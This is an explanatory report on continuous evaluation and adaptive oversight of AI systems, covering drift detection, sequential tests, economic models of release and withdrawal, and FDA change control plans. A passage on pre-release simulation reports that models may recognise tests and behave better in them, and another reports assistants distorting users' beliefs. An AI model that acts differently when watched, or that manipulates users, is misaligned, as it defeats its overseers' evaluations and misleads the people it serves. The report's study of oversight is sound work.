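# Continuous evaluation and adaptive oversight of AI systems

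## What continuous evaluation and adaptive oversight mean

Continuous evaluation is the repeated or ongoing measurement of an AI system's behaviour and effects after the first decision to release it. Under adaptive oversight, evidence from continuous evaluation can change both what the system may do and the rules that govern it. One-time approval, by contrast, is a decision before release that allows a system into use with no scheduled reassessment. Many of the methods used in continuous evaluation and adaptive oversight are older than AI. Regulators of air pollution, aircraft and medicines developed versions of them over several decades, and writers on AI governance have borrowed from those fields.

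Suppose a hospital wants a model to read chest X-rays and flag likely pneumonia. The maker tests the model on X-rays that radiologists have already diagnosed, and it misses 8 of every 100 pneumonia cases. A regulator examines the test, decides that this miss rate is acceptable and approves the model. If oversight ends there, it is one-time approval, and nobody is required to check whether the miss rate is still the same two years later.

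Now suppose that every month the hospital compares the model's flags with the radiologists' final diagnoses. This is continuous evaluation, but nobody has to act on the results, even if the misses climb to 15 in 100. Oversight becomes adaptive when the results change how the model is used or how later models are tested. For example, the hospital might have to stop using the model at 12 misses in 100 until someone finds the cause. If several hospitals report the same problem, the regulator changes the test that the next maker has to pass.

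### Two loops

In the first loop, people re-evaluate the system against a standard and adjust its permissions, which can mean suspending the model. In the second, they revise the standard itself, for example by rewriting the test.

A regulator can re-judge systems repeatedly without ever changing the rules. The hospital could check its miss rate for ten years, suspending and restoring the model as the figure moved, while most of the damage came from false alarms and needless antibiotics. American air-quality policy shows that revising a standard can fix problems that more diligent measurement against the old one would not. Early concern centred on visible black smoke, so the standard for soot counted all the particles suspended in the air. Later studies tied ill health most strongly to the smaller particles, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved the standard to particles under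 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5.

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys how often American regulators revisit existing rules. It reserves the term planned adaptation for programmes that commit in advance to re-examining an existing rule from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new facts for the re-examination. The researchers assembled 32 federal initiatives that supposedly reviewed existing rules, and five qualified. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened and had changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one. The search was informal and the researchers call it preliminary, so five may not be a complete count, but it is a low number for an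 idea that presidents of both parties had endorsed since the 1970s.

Other candidates had only half of planned adaptation. Some agencies changed or scrapped rules without a concerted attempt to learn what effects the rules had had. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a series of studies on the effects of its past safety rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case where the agency had used those studies to adjust the rules.

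Agencies have legitimate reasons to avoid revisiting their rules. It is hard to make a company comply with a rule that may soon be relaxed, reversals look like weakness, and reviewing old rules takes money from a small budget for writing new ones. McCray and colleagues also speculate that firms prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. Where they found planned adaptation, the pressure had come from outside the agency; Congress, for instance, required the air-quality reviews. They also argue that once everyone treats a decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether it was right. When reviews of the particle standard were coming up, Congress gave extra money to a ten-year research effort to inform them. If that pattern holds generally, the prospect of revising rules helps secure funding for the research needed to evaluate them.

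European digital law is similarly lopsided. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) scored eight EU laws, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria of adaptiveness. About three-quarters of the laws required some data collection on their own effects. In all eight, only the European Commission could start a revision, and six qualified the duty to review with phrases such as "where appropriate".

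### How an approval goes stale

The maker may change the system, for example by retraining the pneumonia model on new X-rays, so that the version the regulator examined is no longer in use. This is the easiest case to notice, because the maker changed the system deliberately and knows when. American regulators authorise some changes to medical devices in advance, through predetermined change control plans.

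A model's performance can also change after release, even if the model itself stays the same, because its data, users or surroundings differ from those of the original test. This is called drift. A hospital might get a new scanner that produces different images, its patients might get older because a care home opens nearby, or its radiologists might stop double-checking after a year of good results. Because drift is unplanned, no one announces it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) observe in *The Law of Evaluation* that conventional benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks, cannot capture drift or how people actually use a system. They also describe two memos from the White House budget office to US federal agencies. The 2024 memo called for procedures to catch "degradation" in AI systems, and its 2025 successor called for procedures to catch changes in how they function.

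The problem is an old one in medicine. Drug trials use fairly uniform groups of patients without complicating conditions (MIT Center for International Studies, 2012, *Gradual versus binary drug licensing process*), but doctors then prescribe the drug to large and varied populations, so the trial results may not carry over.

Sometimes a product stays the same and only what people know about it changes. The pain medicine Vioxx was the same pill before and after its serious side effects made headlines. In the hospital's case, a research group elsewhere might discover that models of this type respond to a mark that one brand of scanner leaves on the image, and barely to the lungs. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, 2026) describes how authorities in the early days of steam trains focused on the wrong danger. They worried that passengers would die from lack of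 oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the pressure vessels, which exploded.

Different people notice each of these causes. The maker knows about updates, the hospital is best placed to see drift, and anyone who studies many hospitals at once may discover a new risk. A regulator who hears only from the maker will learn little about drift or new risks.

### The tools

A scheduled review sets a date when a rule must be re-examined. Congress required the EPA to review its main air standards every five years. The agency fell behind and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders, but it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. *Evidence-First Regulation* (Wegener, 2026) proposes scheduled but non-binding reviews to compare a rule's original assumptions with later evidence. The EPA's delays under court-enforceable deadlines give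 little reason to expect agencies to meet non-binding ones.

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to review or act. It can be a date, an event or a number, like the hospital's 12 misses in 100. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators write triggers into statute now, together with sliding scales that tighten duties as models grow more powerful. Companies would then know beforehand which developments bring which obligations, which partly answers the complaint that adaptive rules are unpredictable. But somebody has to choose the number before the evidence is in, and how soon the hospital can detect a real rise in errors depends on how many cases it sees.

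Many triggers depend on incident reports, so they work poorly when people have little reason to file them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long run post-market monitoring, which collects and reviews evidence about products already on sale or in use. To report a suspected side effect, a busy doctor had to infer from thin evidence that the drug was to blame, doubt their own choice of treatment, and then do the paperwork. McCray and colleagues count this system as a weak form of planned adaptation. Civil aviation instead relies on paid investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, which sends teams to every accident and also studies near misses.

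An auditor checks a system or its maker's claims, and needs access to do so. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly licensed a generative AI platform under terms that barred it from conducting any "test or review" of the product. The clause was removed in last-minute negotiations.

Staged permission lets a system do more, in steps, as evidence of safe operation accumulates. The hospital might first let the model act only as a second reader for adult patients, then let it sort the queue, and include children's X-rays last. Withdrawal power is the legal authority to suspend, restrict or remove a system already in use. Without it, the other tools can only produce advice. The bodies that monitor systems often lack this power. The Safety Board, for example, investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. In 1974 cargo doors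 on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the Board's recommendations about the doors. Congress responded by making the Board independent, but the Board can still only recommend changes. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. This protects the findings from pressure, but it also means that the people who produce them cannot act on them.

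A sunset clause makes a rule or a permission lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. A scheduled review, by contrast, leaves the rule in place if no one acts. Lawfare, a law and policy publication, has published an argument that legislators should limit how long technology laws last because they cannot predict the future. But a sunset clause can also end a useful protection because the legislature was busy with something else.

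### Where the ideas come from

Legal scholars call the underlying difficulty the pacing problem. Marchant (2011) wrote in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies develop ever faster while legislation gridlocks, regulation ossifies and courts move slowly. According to Marchant, this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. Planned adaptation addresses the obsolete rules but does less for a technology that no regulator has yet taken on.

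The most developed version of staged permission comes from medicine. In *Adaptive licensing*, Eichler, Oye and colleagues (2012) objected that conventional licensing is binary, because the law treats a therapy as experimental until it is licensed and then presumes it is safe and effective. They proposed that regulators approve a drug early for a limited group of patients, often based on smaller trials, and then review the licence several times, widening or narrowing it as data arrive.

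The case for approving a drug on less evidence depends on what regulators can do afterwards. Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) explain in their follow-up, *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, that regulators once had little power over a drug after approval, so they had to predict its performance and demanded strong evidence up front. Better monitoring and wider legal powers weaken that reason. Eichler and colleagues insist that expected benefits must still exceed expected risks at every stage, and that only the tolerated uncertainty changes. Some of the bodies that assess treatments for health systems saw the approach as an unjustified departure from tried and tested routes, insurers and other payers worried about expensive drugs arriving early, and other critics thought the existing system was flexible enough. A hospital or AI regulator that accepts early approval but skimps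 on monitoring takes on the extra uncertainty without the means to reduce it.

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, apply the argument to AI and criticize what they call "one-and-done" regulation. Their main example is the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems into tiers of risk, and foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, did not fit. Legislators added provisions for them midway, which was possible only because negotiations were still open. Reuel and Undheim propose standing government committees with outside experts, update rounds fixed in advance, a shorter legal route for new requirements and mandatory registers of AI incidents. They concede that fast revision can leave loopholes, cut analysis short, unsettle businesses and give industry more chances to capture the process. Their remedies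 include consultation phases and transition periods, which are sensible but sacrifice some of the speed the proposals are meant to provide.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) reject the choice between regulating AI now and waiting, because it assumes that governments get only one chance to regulate. They want regulators to improve how they learn as well as the rules they write, but admit that hard-won political compromises tend to persist even when the evidence turns against them. Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, would make adaptive regulation the default for emerging technologies. They do not think periodic review is enough for extreme risks, so they recommend scenario planning to imagine those harms before they occur. They also warn that companies may respond to a rule by finding ways around it, in which case regulators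 are measuring conditions that the rule has already changed.

### Five questions

The word "adaptive" covers a hospital with a spreadsheet and a regulator that rewrites its own tests. Five questions tell such arrangements apart, and for the pneumonia model the answers might run like this:

1. What do people watch? The miss rate, monthly. They ought to watch false alarms too.
2. Who does the watching? Here the hospital, which sees its own patients and nobody else's. The maker, the regulator or an outside auditor would each have different access and different interests.
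3. What triggers action? Twelve misses in 100, or a report of serious harm to a patient.
4. Who can restrict or withdraw the system? The hospital can switch it off on its own wards, but taking it out of every hospital needs a regulator with withdrawal power.
5. How do the rules themselves change? The regulator rewrites the pre-release test when several hospitals report the same fault. If that is nobody's job, the next model will pass the old test.

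## When watching after release beats a single approval

Whether continuous evaluation beats a single approval depends mostly on which failures people can find only after release and how much of the damage they can still undo once they find them.

Suppose a chat assistant fails badly once in every 100,000 uses, and its maker runs 1,000 test prompts before release. The chance that none of them triggers the failure is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 99%. After release, at a million uses a day, the same failure occurs about ten times a day. The test missed it because the test was too small, not because the testers were careless or the system changed after release.

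Under the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which a run of n trials would still have no failures 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30.

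| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The bound holds only if the test cases resemble real use and the testers would recognise a failure. Drug regulators require the rule when trials record no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They also want companies to use it for side effects first discovered after a drug goes on sale, which can give odd results. If a drug was tried on 300 people, the rule puts the maximum rate of the new side effect at 1 in 100, even if the true rate is one in a million.

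### Stretching the pre-release test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast the risk of harmful answers across many more prompts. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, which is informative even when every answer in the test happens to be harmless. They took the ten highest values, rescaled them so that they fell roughly on a straight line, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

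The line misleads when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts after release will contain about a hundred. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they found the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. They propose training the model itself until its rare failures follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two experimental settings.

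*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests a candidate model on recent conversations with an existing model. The company removes the existing model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour before release, then compared them with the model's behaviour in real use. Across several releases the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Models also seem to classify replayed conversations much as they do real ones, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost all of the traditional evaluations.

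Even so, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, each kind of failure could occur up to about five times a day without being measured. The method also needs traffic from a model already in use, so the company is in effect using continuous evaluation of one model to test the next before release. FDA-style approval of frontier models, which some writers propose, would face the same limit.

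The maker of the chat assistant can't learn from ten failures a day if it doesn't notice them. If one affected user in a hundred complains, it gets one complaint every ten days, mixed in with all the others. Some harms produce no complaint at all. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI assistant might distort a user's beliefs or actions. At the rates it found, an assumed 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000, or roughly one in 1,300, with a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. A decent pre-release sample would include several of these, but it wouldn't show whether users later acted on them and regretted it, and those users may never come back to say so.

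### How long a decline takes to show

Drift usually makes a common error somewhat more common, and the people watching for it need enough cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. Suppose a chest X-ray model used to catch 90% of pneumonia cases, a figure that doctors call its sensitivity, and now catches 85%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The standard formula gives

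n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250.

All 250 patients must have confirmed pneumonia, because the model can't miss a case in a healthy patient. A hospital that sees five such patients a week needs about a year to reach 250, while twenty such hospitals pooling their data need less than three weeks. If the decline affects all twenty, the model misses about 250 extra cases across them in the year it takes each to reach that number alone, compared with about 13 if they pool their data.

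Pooling works less well when the decline is local. One hospital's new scanner may ruin the model's performance there but barely change the average across twenty hospitals. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found the same problem with scores given to chatbot answers. A test on the pooled scores never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did. Hospitals that pool data should therefore also keep their own counts, even though those will be slow to reveal a decline.

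Confirmed diagnoses are often scarce. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring across hospitals, tracked how often each chest X-ray product reported a finding, which requires no confirmed diagnosis. A jump in reported pneumonia could then mean that the model has drifted or that more patients have pneumonia that winter. The researchers adjusted only for age and sex. They also lost one site's raw monitoring data, which had passed a 30-day retention limit before they tried to extract them.

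A model's success can also remove the evidence that it was right. Some models predict HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs prevent an infection, the prediction later looks wrong. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* observes that this bias grows as the model does more good. Doctors could fix it by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but once the tool has become standard care, this may harm those patients. Autonomous X-ray reporting has a related problem, because without a radiologist reading the image, there is no second reading to compare with the model's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the images that the AI has classified as normal. A small sample keeps the extra work low, but it will contain few missed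 cases, so the arithmetic above applies again.

### False alarms and the gambler's test

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, run every week on fresh, independent data, has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of raising at least one false alarm within a year. The hospital that suspends its model at 12 misses in 100 also risks false alarms from repeated checks. With 20 confirmed cases a month, three misses are enough to trigger a suspension, and a model that still misses only 8 in 100 will reach three misses in about one month in five.

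Companies that monitor chatbots often rerun a statistical test for change on a sliding window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. When Li tried this on data in which nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual statistics assume the analyst fixed the sample size beforehand. Repeating the test until it raises an alarm violates that assumption.

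A sequential test lets people check the results after every case. One version works like a gambler betting against the claim that the model is still healthy. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Each time the X-ray model misses a case of pneumonia, the money is multiplied by 1.5, which is the suspected miss rate of 15% divided by the healthy rate of 10%. Each time the model catches a case, the money is multiplied by 0.944, which is 85% divided by 90%. If the model is still healthy, the average factor is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average.

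*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces such tests to a result Jean Ville proved in 1939. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game goes on. The hospital can therefore check the gambler's money after every patient and sound the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It may also stop for any reason, provided the decision does not depend on future data (*The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test*, 2020). If sensitivity has fallen to 85%, the money reaches 20 after about 260 cases on average, close to the 250 that the one-off test needed.

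After a year of good performance, the gambler typically has only about 0.07 units left, so a decline that begins then takes almost twice as long to detect. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this delay because its running total of evidence never falls below its starting point, but it loses the lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a clinic that collects 100 CT images a day, with unsuitable images rising from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% in the second month. The CUSUM chart flagged the change after two days. A simpler rule, which flags any single day more than three standard deviations from normal, flagged day 34 but did not flag most of the days that followed.

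Vaccine researchers have long used sequential tests. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 studies that tracked vaccines after approval. Over half looked at the data weekly, and 61% used versions of a sequential test called MaxSPRT. At each look, researchers compare how well the data fit an increased risk with how well they fit no added risk. They declare a signal if the ratio of the two passes a critical value computed before surveillance began, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains. Two-thirds of the 18 studies only detected signals and didn't report a stronger study to check them.

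A sound test can still mislead if the way people record events changes. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its methods on whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, which contradicted the trials before licensing. The recorded seizure rate had changed over time, most likely because sites had become better at collecting data.

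Another language model, called a "judge", often scores a chatbot's answers. The judge's provider may update it without notice, which can lower the scores even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Li keeps a fixed set of answers that humans have already scored and regularly has the current judge score them again. Because those answers never change, only a change in the judge can shift their scores. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a silent version change, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter scoring prompt had also contaminated the main monitor.

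Ville's guarantee requires the game to be fair when nothing is wrong, and real data can violate this condition, for example when successive observations depend on one another. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied sequential detectors to real streams of forecasts, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The damage came from the automatic response to the alarms. A hospital that lets an alarm shut off a model automatically would be wise to test the alarm first on data from a period when the model was working well, and count the false alarms.

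### What withdrawal can undo

Early detection helps little if withdrawing the system does not stop the harm. In this example with invented numbers, a system can run for two periods. It has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Each period, it brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and does harm of 3 if it is unsafe. A perfect test before release takes one period and reduces the net benefit by 0.1. One period of real use also reveals whether the system is safe.

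| Policy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without review | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Test first, release if safe | −0.1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Release, withdraw after period 1 if unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Release, but withdrawal cannot stop the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Releasing the system with the option to withdraw it has a value 0.3 higher than testing first. Of that difference, 0.2 comes from using the system a period earlier and 0.1 from skipping the test. If withdrawal cannot stop the harm, the value of release drops to 0.4 and testing first is better.

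Most real cases lie in between. If monitoring catches an unsafe system with probability q, and withdrawal then prevents a fraction f of the second period's harm, release is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × q × f. It beats testing first only if q × f is more than one half. Even monitoring that catches the problem 70% of the time, followed by a withdrawal that prevents 70% of the harm, falls just short at 0.49. If the harm is above 4.5 per period, testing first is better even with perfect detection and complete withdrawal.

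A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, so f may be close to 1 for future harm. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall the copies, so f is close to zero for harm that copies can do. Slow or hidden harm lowers q instead.

Withdrawing a system can also do harm, because people have come to depend on it. If withdrawing an unsafe system causes a loss of 1.5, the value of releasing first falls to 0.7, the same as testing first. If the loss is between 1.5 and 3, a regulator who finds the problem should still withdraw the system, but should have tested it before release. Above 3, the regulator does better to leave an unsafe system running, because withdrawing it does more harm than leaving it in use for another period.

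The illustration overstates how well testing works, since no affordable test is certain to catch a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. It also suggests that a regulator must choose between testing and monitoring, when a regulator can require the tests that are good at finding common faults and still monitor for the rest.

### Three economic models of release and withdrawal

Economists have worked out versions of this trade-off in more detail. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model, and the example above is a special case of it. A planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each period. Adoption brings a known benefit and, with some probability, a larger harm. People can find out whether the harm exists only by using AI. The chance of finding out equals the share of society that adopts it, so full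 adoption is certain to settle the question.

If adoption is reversible, Gans finds that the planner should adopt fully or not at all, and that the chance to learn can justify adoption even when the first period is a losing bet. With the example's numbers, adoption pays as long as the chance of harm is below 40%; without any learning, the limit is 25%. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption in the first period is best only below about 14%. At the example's 20%, the best first step is adoption by about two-thirds, worth 0.47, which is a mathematical argument for staged permission. (These figures come from the paper's payoff functions, because two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 draft contain algebra slips.)

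Gans wrote partly in answer to Acemoglu and Lensman, who recommend delay. In their model, people learn about harm as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, so early adoption teaches nothing and may be impossible to reverse. Much of the disagreement over how fast to release AI depends on this assumption. Gans thinks that laboratory study works where the laboratory resembles the world, as with many physical products, and works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the system. For example, a school might see students lose motivation in the first year of AI tutoring and learn more by the third. But this example also counts against Gans's model, because one period of use would give the wrong answer. The model also treats an absence of reported harm as a good sign, though harms like those in *Who's in Charge?* may simply go unreported.

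*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) focuses on the cost of undoing an approval. A regulator allows or blocks an activity whose effect on society is uncertain. If a firm goes ahead, everyone learns the effect after one period, and the regulator may then order the firm to stop, at a cost to the firm. If that cost is low enough, the regulator may do well to allow an activity it expects to be harmful on average, because it can keep the good outcomes and cut short the bad ones.

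The paper also contains perhaps the best theoretical argument for one-time approval, which is that the prospect of a later review can scare off firms whose products would benefit society. If the firm in the example earns a profit of 0.1 per period and a withdrawal order costs it 1, its expected profit is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.02. It therefore never launches, and society loses a system worth 0.8. If the regulator promises not to review the system again, the firm launches and society gets 0.4. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that such a promise can help only when the firm would gain less from the activity than society does. Even then, compensating the firm for the risk would be better, since a payment of slightly more than 0.02 would persuade it to launch and the regulator could still order withdrawal. The regulator could also promise to review leniently, but outsiders could hardly check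 whether it was keeping that promise. The argument for promising not to review fits a small maker of a hospital tool better than a company that earns well from every extra month on the market.

Firms can also make withdrawal harder on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren discuss Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European authorities approved in 2014. The European Commission had expected the two services to be technically difficult to integrate, but Facebook later integrated them substantially, which would make a break-up more costly. In their model, a firm that can choose the cost of undoing its activity sets it higher than is good for society, which strengthens the case for scrutiny before release. An AI company that builds its model into a hospital's record system also makes the model harder to remove, whether it means to or not.

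A pending review can improve a firm's conduct when only the firm knows the true effect of what is being reviewed. For example, a merged company might keep prices low to convince the regulator that the merger did no harm. In the model, this good behaviour lasts only until the review, because there is no second one. Repeated reviews would prolong the incentive, although Ottaviani and Wickelgren do not apply their model to continuous evaluation.

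In both of these models the truth can come out all at once, whereas in *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) noisy evidence builds up gradually before and after release. A product is either good or bad for society. Testing before release costs money. After release, evidence is free but may arrive at a different speed, and a bad product does damage in the meantime. The ideal regulator tracks the current probability that the product is good and uses three thresholds. It abandons testing if the probability falls to the lowest threshold, approves the product if it reaches the highest, and withdraws an approved product if it falls to the middle one.

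Approving a product thus requires stronger evidence than keeping it on the market. Even if confidence in a product falls below the level needed for approval, it may be right to keep it on the market, because withdrawal is permanent in the model and further use may restore confidence. This argument is weaker for AI systems. A hospital, for example, can suspend an AI system for a month and then switch it back on. If suspension causes little disruption, the hospital can suspend the system early.

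In practice the firm pays for testing and decides how long to continue. Henry and colleagues assume that it earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release immediately and never withdraw. They compare approval rules, withdrawal orders and liability, which makes the firm pay while a harmful product is on the market. The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If that share is small, the regulator should rely mainly on liability, which discourages firms from continuing to test unpromising products in the hope of approval. If it is large, as with a vaccine, firms stop testing too early. The regulator should then drop liability and set both approval and withdrawal standards below the ideal, so that firms have more to gain from further testing.

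Henry and colleagues cite aviation in support of this lenient regulation. American regulators delegate much certification work to manufacturers, and they certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight. This fits the prediction that regulators will be lenient, but the plane later had two fatal crashes, so it is poor evidence that they should have been lenient.

The model has a more basic problem with AI. It assumes that a product is permanently good or bad, so every month of clean evidence counts forever. When a system drifts or its maker updates it, old evidence loses value, and a regulator who still gives that evidence full weight will be slow to notice that the product has changed. Henry and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the evidence, which is reasonable for drug trials with legal reporting duties but much less so for a company's private chat logs.

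Firms may prefer not to investigate whether their products cause harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), model a firm that can spend resources either on making its product work or on investigating its harms, and a regulator who can investigate only after release. They find that fines, bans and investigation budgets can lead the regulator to efficient decisions, but that the firm then has no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm would only bring the firm a fine. When the expected harm is large, evidence might prevent a ban, but the fine would take all the profit. To make firms look for harm before release, lawmakers would have to accept some less efficient regulatory decisions after release, for instance by capping fines on dangerous products or by letting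 the regulator ban less dangerous ones without proof.

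## How the US approves changes to medical AI in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that, under US law, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same afterwards. The maker usually has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That is tolerable for an infusion pump that its maker redesigns every few years, but the maker of a chest X-ray model may want to retrain it every few months, and doctors would have to keep using the older version while the FDA reviewed each application.

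If the maker could change the model freely, hospitals would soon be using a model that no regulator had examined. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen described the "update problem", in which a regulator that has found an algorithm safe must decide whether to authorise only that version or let the algorithm go on learning. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, writes that device rules have typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. But a locked model's performance can still drift. Babic and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to put continuous monitoring of risk ahead of planning for future changes. The United States has since made much more progress on planned changes than on monitoring.

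### What a plan contains

The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA authorises the two together. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's procedure and keeps the device within its intended use. The FDA may also require updated labelling, performance requirements for each change, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

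Makers can submit a plan through any of three routes to market. In a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for high-risk devices. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices on the FDA's list took the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the device used for comparison in a 510(k) has changed under a plan, Section 515C requires the maker to use the version from before those changes. This prevents competitors from relying on a version the FDA has not examined. The updated version can be used for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

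The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that binds neither makers nor the agency. The agency reissued it in August 2025, keeping the same three parts of a plan and the same three routes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the 2025 version also includes a flowchart and example scenarios.

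The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. One of its invented examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves likely cases up the radiologist's queue. The plan is to retrain the software to raise its sensitivity to a stated level and to add compatible X-ray machines. The maker should also state how often it expects to release updates, whether every hospital will get the same one, and whether people or software will install them. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, but suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go.

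The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect new images, establish the correct diagnoses and keep the test images away from the people training the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift.
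- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all chosen beforehand.
- **Update procedures:** how the maker will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The maker should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall by 3 percentage points per update. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 75% over five updates. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would block the second 3-point loss.

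The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, the feeding-tube software might work well on a new brand of X-ray machine, and a retrained version might work well on the old machines, but neither result would show how the retrained version performs on the new machines.

### What stays outside, and what happens when an update fails

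If the maker of the feeding-tube software retrains it on the same images to recognise a collapsed lung, the maker needs a new application because the plan did not list this use. This is true even if the software recognises a collapsed lung just as accurately. In another of the FDA's examples, intensive-care software raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining on more data. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. Even if this makes the product better, the maker has to apply again before advertising the new ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The maker of a tool for analysing skin lesions may extend it to other phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but has to apply again to extend it to heat-sensing cameras or to offer it to patients instead of doctors.

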